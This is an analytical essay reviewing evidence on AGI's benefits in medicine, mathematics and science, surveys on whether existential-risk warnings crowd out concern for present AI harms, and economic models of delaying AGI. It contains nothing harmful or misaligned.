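Fengli Xu, who teaches information science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sometimes asks an audience of researchers whether AlphaFold would help with their projects. Few raise their hands, according to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. When Xu offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80% to 90% say yes. This is a good argument for generality, provided a general-purpose model is as useful as a junior PhD student.

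### The case for AGI

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to build AGI safely and why it wants to build it. They consider AGI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They acknowledge that not building AGI would be the easiest way to avoid harm from it, but say this would mean giving up massive benefits.

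Shah and colleagues expect AGI to raise living standards, partly by making research more productive. They cite an estimate that each dollar spent on research and development returns at least $4 to society. They also expect AGI to improve teaching and healthcare directly. Knowledge could grow faster, they argue, because a company could run many copies of an AGI on the same problem, and each copy could draw on whole fields of literature. They also think AGI would lower barriers to innovation, so that a small organisation could take on problems that now require a large, wealthy one.

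Some of their figures are less relevant than they look. For example, they cite an estimate that world output in 2100 would be 56% higher if every child acquired basic skills. This measures the value of solving the problem, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem AGI tutors would solve.

Several of the examples Shah and colleagues give don't need AGI. One specialised system predicted which small genetic changes cause disease. Another, a graph neural network, found 2.2 million new crystals, a discovery they describe as "feasible with only current technology". They do cite one experiment with a general-purpose model, but that model, GPT-4, already exists. Practising with it improved people's performance on maths problems from the SAT.

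Company leaders promise more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. Altman relied on a similar hope when he defended the Sora app by saying that OpenAI needed capital for AI that can do science. All three run companies that benefit when investors believe such predictions, so the predictions need independent support.

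### Language models and doctors

In trials, language models alone have often done better than people using them. In one trial described by Sánchez, 50 American doctors diagnosed complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can quickly check a spot that software has marked. If so, a model that is better than its users may not help them much, because they can't tell when to believe it.

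Other trials were more favourable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, but they took about two minutes longer per case. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) also found a benefit for students.

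*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist used AMIE and another worked without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it.

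AMIE's developers adapted it to this field using specialists' feedback on just nine cases, whereas Transpara's developers needed more than 200,000 mammograms. The comparison favours AMIE, because it worked from written reports and didn't have to learn to read scans. Still, some diseases are so rare that nobody will ever collect enough cases to train a specialised system, and a general-purpose model may be the only kind of AI that can help with them. More than half of American states have no specialist centre for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, one of the diseases in the trial, so many patients there see a general cardiologist.

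In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists also reported that AMIE had hallucinated in a way that was probably clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that wasn't in the imaging report. It withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it, which a less expert user might not have done. The trial also used old records, so it can't show whether any patient would have lived longer.

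### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model with real patients. Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of its primary care. At 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, the researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without GPT-4o. For officers who had it, the model read their notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice.

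The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups had attended a different mix of clinics, and once the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that GPT-4o helped patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a large effect, a halving of failures. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

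The officers' work did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as good when the officer had used the model. The model cost about four cents per patient. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

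Yet the officers fully followed this advice only 19.5% of the time. The experts thought the officers' decision to follow or ignore it was justified in just 28.4% of cases. Much of the possible benefit was therefore lost after the model gave good advice. Something similar may have happened in a hospital emergency department, where doctors used a language model less and less over a four-week pilot, according to *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*.

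### Advice for the public

People without medical training may have the most to gain from a general-purpose model, because many have no doctor to ask. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

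Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned one only about 66% to 73% of the time, often because the participant had left out important details. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 35% of the time. Participants without a language model named a relevant condition more often, and did about equally well at deciding what to do.

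The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now old, and a newer, more capable one might fix part of the problem by asking for details that a patient forgets to mention. But the gap between 95% and 35% wasn't due to a lack of medical knowledge, and Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions didn't predict the gap. Developers could work on the problem using the models they already have, by testing them with ordinary people before release.

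### Cancer drugs

General-purpose models have suggested cancer treatments that worked in laboratory tests. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses two systems, described in Nature in 2026, that generate hypotheses and analyse data. One is Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents built on Gemini. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) reports that Google's researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of its suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory at concentrations that doctors could use in patients.

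This is probably the best documented contribution of a general-purpose model to cancer research, but it is a long way from a treatment. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish prove useless or harmful in people. The other system, Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also identified only a candidate drug, in its case for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. By comparison, the MASAI trial measured the results of specialised software in more than 105,000 women.

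### A proof in 88 hours

General-purpose AI has achieved far more in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof.

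The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which relied heavily on AI, that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force. Whoever deserves the credit, AI did much of the work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

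The proof also supports the argument about running many copies of a system at once. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one mathematician a century of working day and night. No specialised system had come close to solving this problem.

It is weaker evidence that AI will soon cure diseases. Peter Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a computer can check a proof, but a prediction about a protein has to be tested in a laboratory and in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford scientist, told Hall that existing automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

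### More ideas than scientists can test

A survey of 637 British and American scientists (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*) found signs of this difference. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments.

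The saving is also smaller than it sounds, because nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The scientists estimated their own savings, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Most of the researchers work for Google.

Better evidence is hard to find. A well-known 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined AI's effect on research, but Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) notes that MIT later said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". OpenAI reported that nearly 98% of scientists in a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that these were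 250 people answering a hypothetical question, so the figure measures optimism.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that more than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading or writing. Anthropic studied 207,049 research sessions with Claude and found that scientists used it most for work it already did well, rather than for the problems they found hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

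Saving scientists time doesn't necessarily lead to more important discoveries. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that about half of the scientists in Google's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI tools help individual careers while narrowing the range of topics science as a whole investigates.

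Defenders of AGI can reply that a better model would choose better experiments. If twice as many of its drug candidates worked, the same laboratories could produce twice as many treatments. Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect could get through them faster. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that AI can do it. Codreanu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, which may be excellent or mediocre.

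### Which benefits a halt would cost

The benefits that people credit to AI fall into three classes, and a halt to AGI work would affect each differently.

Specialised systems already deliver many of these benefits. Besides breast screening, the usual examples are AlphaFold and hurricane forecasting. More than 3.3 million scientists have used AlphaFold's protein structures, according to the Google executive Manyika in *Introductory Notes* (2026). Google DeepMind's weather model now predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialised systems have the best evidence of benefit because researchers can compare a forecast with the storm, or one group of patients with another. A halt limited to general-purpose models would leave these systems running.

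Current general-purpose models provide a second class of benefits, including saved time, better medical notes and mathematical proofs. The evidence for these is uneven. The Navier–Stokes proof is certain, but the time savings are self-reported, and the Kenyan trial didn't establish a benefit to patients. During a halt to training new models, hospitals could still learn to use the existing ones better, which matters because so much good advice now goes unused. But the halt would mean giving up further improvement. If developers had stopped for good at GPT-4, which many signatories of the pause letter might have welcomed, AI would almost certainly not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

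Scientists also use general-purpose and specialised models together. In Codreanu and colleagues' data, they use language models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own field. A better language model could therefore make specialised models more useful, even if it can't replace them.

The third class is benefits that people expect only from AGI, such as cures for most diseases and a huge rise in living standards. These would be by far the largest benefits, and a halt would delay all of them for as long as it lasted. The evidence for them is also the weakest, because it consists of predictions and of results from fields such as mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check.

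Whether AGI already exists partly determines how much of this third class a halt would delay. If Jensen Huang was right that it arrived with GPT-6 Astra, scientists can start looking for the cures with models they already have, and a halt to training stronger ones would delay much less. If he was wrong, defenders of AGI work need a reason to think that the next models will achieve in medicine what current ones haven't. The best reason is how quickly AI went from failing at school arithmetic to solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

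## Surveys on whether AGI crowds out concern for present harms

Some critics say that talk of AGI and extinction distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubted this, based on a few examples. Because the claim is about how people behave, researchers can also test part of it directly by showing some people warnings of catastrophe and then asking what worries them.

### An experiment with headlines

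*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was in the next ten years, and how big its impact would be.

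The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the warnings' effect on ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
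| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the critics would predict. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which raises the chance of false positives. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18 rise in February is clearly more than noise.

The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. After the correction, this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). It is the only sign of distraction among these results, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated more statements. The June figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

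The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, as does its discussion, which states without qualification that such warnings do not reduce concern about immediate harms. The summary of the results uses more cautious wording, reporting no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the long-term discussion is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, posted on LessWrong, a discussion site where many contributors fear extinction from AI, overstates the result by treating the experiment as having disproved the critics' claim.

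Hoes and Gilardi also report that people worry more about present harms than about existential ones. Participants rated present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm would end humanity. Perhaps they didn't take the question literally.

I would put less weight on these levels than on the differences between groups, because the participants were recruited from Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, and its users can differ a lot from the public.

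For that reason, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes polls of this kind from its comparison of surveys. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Comparing groups within a volunteer sample is safer because every group contains the same kind of volunteer.

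### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The experiment measured people's views just after they read five headlines. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so comparing the groups can't show how that coverage affected everyone's views.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of adding a warning about extinction to what people already knew. But a newspaper may run a story about extinction instead of one about deepfakes, and readers then lose whatever concern the deepfake story would have raised. The study did not measure the effect of such editorial choices.

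People can also rate everything as more worrying at once, whereas funders and legislatures have limited money and time, as Richards and colleagues described. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says that the experiment is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

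*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out. This suggests that lawmakers can hear about extinction risk without forgetting present harms, though one committee's advice doesn't show how Parliament spent its time.

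### Searches, grants and laws after the 2023 warnings

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for signs of such distraction in the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. The analysis appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers consider extinction from AI one of the world's most important problems and had reason to welcome its conclusion. Grunewald works in AI governance and discloses being closer to the side concerned with extinction risk.

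Organisations that work on present harms continued to receive grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

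Google search data was also mostly reassuring. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the spring of 2023 than before. Grunewald also used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise with interest in existential risk, perhaps because journalists covering the warnings wanted a critic to respond. But the model also linked interest in existential risk to slightly fewer searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright". The copyright result means little because the term covers far more than AI.

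In policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit is a counterexample, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said at the outset that they thought existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms.

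Later events fit Grunewald's conclusion. The United States, Britain and the European Union all passed laws against sexual deepfakes while warnings about extinction continued.

All of this evidence compares the periods before and after the warnings, which is a weak method here because ChatGPT had come out only months earlier and was making every subject connected with AI more popular. A grant that quadrupled might have grown even more without the warnings about extinction. Foundations also take months to decide, as Grunewald admits, so grants made in August 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. The Ford Foundation was already a major funder of work on present harms, and crowding out would be easier to see in a foundation that had to choose between the two causes.

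Grunewald concludes that the argument about distraction is itself a distraction, because if the two sides agreed on how likely extinction was, they would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved. That is largely right about attention, but a company could still neglect present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### What developers pay attention to

AI companies seldom publish how much they spend on reducing present harms, so outsiders rely on limited evidence, such as the tiny size of Grok's safety team and Sam Altman's remark that almost all of OpenAI's research effort was focused on AGI. That remark is hard to interpret because OpenAI may count work on hallucination as part of building AGI. Still, if these companies have too few people working on present harms, building better models is a more likely cause than research on extinction, because it employs far more people.

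*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) measures attention indirectly by comparing the risks developers list in model cards (documents that describe a model to its users) with the risks researchers discuss and the harms recorded in a public database of AI incidents. Malicious use made up more than 22% of the recorded harms and 17% of the risks researchers discussed, but only 4% of the risks developers listed.

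Developers therefore seem to pay too little attention to deepfakes, fraud and similar abuse. The comparison is rough, since the database includes only what people reported, and developers may leave misuse out of a model card because they consider it the user's fault. These percentages also don't show that concern about AGI caused the neglect, since someone who releases a small image model may never think about AGI.

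### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly." Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share, 63%, in February.

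The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should prioritise, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The priorities Ortutay and Sanders describe also include the environment and the economy, but not deepfakes, misinformation or wrong answers.

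Roser compared five surveys that used randomly recruited samples and asked about AI in different ways. Each found that more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and now outnumber them by more than five to one.

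Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 38% were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. The question covered only this danger, so the answers don't show that 73% rank extinction above other harms. Many respondents would probably say they were concerned about deepfakes too.

Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people respond more to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, and the paper came out before the 2026 polls. If the paper is right, campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms even when they fear extinction most.

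None of these polls asked people to choose between preventing a loss of control and fixing deepfakes, misinformation and errors. A 2023 British survey came a little closer by asking the public to pick from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. Respondents most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But asking about "people's lives" encourages answers about everyday harms, and the survey is more than three years old.

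### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) put the same list to researchers who had recently posted AI papers online and got the same top three from 4,260 usable responses. The researchers and the British public differed much more on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, which 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public believed.

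O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted the answers by topic.

| Greatest worry | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Hallucination and other failures of accuracy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
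| Existential risk | 3% |

The paper emphasizes the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. But answers from people who fear that AI will escape human control might have been counted under "alignment and control". Together the two categories total as much as 7%, about the same as jobs and more than hallucination. Answers about malicious use could likewise refer to anything from fake nudes to biological weapons. Present harms still rank higher overall, though by less than the 3% suggests.

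The survey is also out of date, since researchers answered it in the summer of 2024, more than two years before GPT-6 Astra. Only about 5% of those invited completed it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later study, gives a different impression. In late 2025, its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. If governments and companies adopted practical safeguards, the experts expected the chance to fall below 10% for false information but stay above 10% for dangerous capabilities. Experts who join a three-round study of AI risk probably take such risks more seriously than most researchers do. Even so, their answers suggest that a harm can deserve early attention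 because it is easier to reduce, even if another harm is worse.

In a survey for its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closest to asking directly about AGI and priorities (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, so the people who build frontier models had little influence on the result.

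The 77% do not necessarily think known harms should be solved before pursuing AGI. A researcher could want an acceptable balance of risks and benefits because they worry about deepfakes or extinction, or as a condition for building AGI safely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a range of concerns in experts' written answers. One expert thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another thought it was that people would dismiss catastrophe as impossible.

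### Why "slower" doesn't mean "fix this first"

People can want AI to slow down for many reasons, so the 64% who think it is developing too fast don't necessarily support the harms-first view. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Someone who fears losing a job to AI has no reason to feel better when chatbots stop making mistakes, because a more reliable chatbot might replace that person sooner.

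People can also want present harms fixed without caring how fast AI develops. If someone turns a woman's photo into a fake nude, she may want the picture removed, the culprit prosecuted and the app banned. She could get all of that while companies kept training larger models, and a slowdown wouldn't give her any of it.

Other polls are ambiguous in the same way. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. Careful development could mean testing each product before release, which needn't delay research. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but a person could think this and want only better copyright law.

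Respondents also answered these questions without being told that a slowdown might delay a medical treatment or leave a fault in current models unrepaired for longer. Pollsters testing the harms-first view would ask whether companies should stop training more capable models until deepfakes and false answers had fallen to a stated level, and would mention the possible downsides of waiting.

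## Economic models of delaying AGI

Delaying AGI work could reduce present harms in two ways. It would postpone any harm from the next models, and it could free people and money to repair the harm that existing models do. However, everyone would go without the benefits of the next models during the delay. Simple arithmetic is enough to compare these gains and losses, though economists have also built fuller models of the choice.

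### A simple comparison

A delay of T years pays if

T × h + s × H × Y > T × b

- h is the harm that new models would add each year.
- H is the yearly harm from existing models.
- s is the share of H that the freed effort removes.
- Y is the number of years the repair lasts.
- b is the yearly benefit that only new models would bring.

As an illustration in arbitrary units, suppose that T = 2, h = 3, H = 8, s = 0.25, Y = 10 and b = 10. The delay prevents 2 × 3 = 6 units of new harm and repairs 0.25 × 8 × 10 = 20 units of existing harm, a total of 26 units. It also forgoes 2 × 10 = 20 units of benefit, so the net gain is 6 units.

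Most of that gain comes from the repair. If a new law or the threat of lawsuits would have made companies do the same repair without a delay, the delay gains only 6 units and loses 20. If the law would achieve part of the repair, only the rest counts as a gain from the delay. With these numbers, a delay is worthwhile only if it removes over 17.5 percentage points more of the existing harm than the law would remove alone.

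A longer delay isn't necessarily better. If four years of delay repaired no more harm than two, it would gain 32 units and lose 40. The break-even point is just under three years. Engineers tend to make the easy repairs first, so each additional year of delay tends to achieve less, which weakens the case for waiting until the harms are solved.

The value of h could also be negative, since new models that hallucinate less might reduce harm. The value of b should include only benefits that need new models, so software for reading mammograms doesn't count. The calculation also has to measure the harm of a fake nude and the benefit of a cured disease in the same unit, and people who think in terms of rights will reject that comparison.

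### Adding the risk of catastrophe

If AGI could cause a catastrophe, the left side of the comparison also includes p × L, where p is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe and L is the loss if one happens. If L is 10,000 units, or a thousand years of the benefits from new models, lowering the probability by 0.2 percentage points is worth 20 units, as much as the entire repair.

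| Situation | Net gain from delay | Benefit lost | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay brings the repair | 26 | 20 | Yes |
| Law would bring the same repair anyway | 6 | 20 | No |
| Delay brings the repair, but new models would have cut harm by 3 a year | 14 | 20 | No |
| Law brings the repair, and delay lowers the risk by 0.2 points | 26 | 20 | Yes |
| Delay brings the repair but raises the risk by 0.1 points | 16 | 20 | No |

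A delay might raise the risk if, for example, a less careful company took the lead. Nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, but changes that small reverse the result. Someone who thinks a delay would lower the risk by a full percentage point, worth 100 units, can ignore the other terms, including the one for deepfakes.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models, people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year of use makes them richer by a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. They should stop when

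v(c) = g/δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v(c), so it is worthwhile only while g is larger. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises until the gamble stops being worthwhile.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v(c), the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI made the economy grow by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ would be 10, and people should run the AI until v(c) rose from 6 to 10. At a 2% risk, g/δ would be 5, so they should never start. Jones stresses that both risk figures are made up.

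How long it takes v(c) to reach 10, and therefore how much extinction risk is acceptable, depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. They should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

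In the other model, people take the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies taking little risk with AGI, but halving the death rate justifies a great deal, because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. This is the best support that economic theory offers for the benefits argument for AGI, which has relied more on cures than on wealth.

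However, Jones assumes that the death rate falls only if people use the dangerous AI. If specialised systems could halve the death rate without it, Jones's formula, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 4% instead of 29%. If they achieved half of that reduction, the maximum would be about 18%. The acceptable risk in this model therefore depends heavily on which benefits require AGI, though nobody has shown that either kind of AI can halve the death rate.

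Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) adds this option and economic growth without AI, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on reducing the risk of catastrophes.

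### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay depending on whose lives he counts. In 2003, he argued that even a very long delay in technology could in theory be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk, giving weight to everyone who might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people alive now, for whom waiting has a serious downside because about 170,000 people die every day.

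Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately is better than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

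The more realistic choice is when to launch AGI. The table shows the best waiting time for several starting levels of risk, depending on the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
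| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk. The 2.5% who die that year lose an 80% chance of a long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. At a starting risk of 50%, the first year removes 5 points of risk for a loss of about 1.25 points, so a much longer wait is worthwhile.

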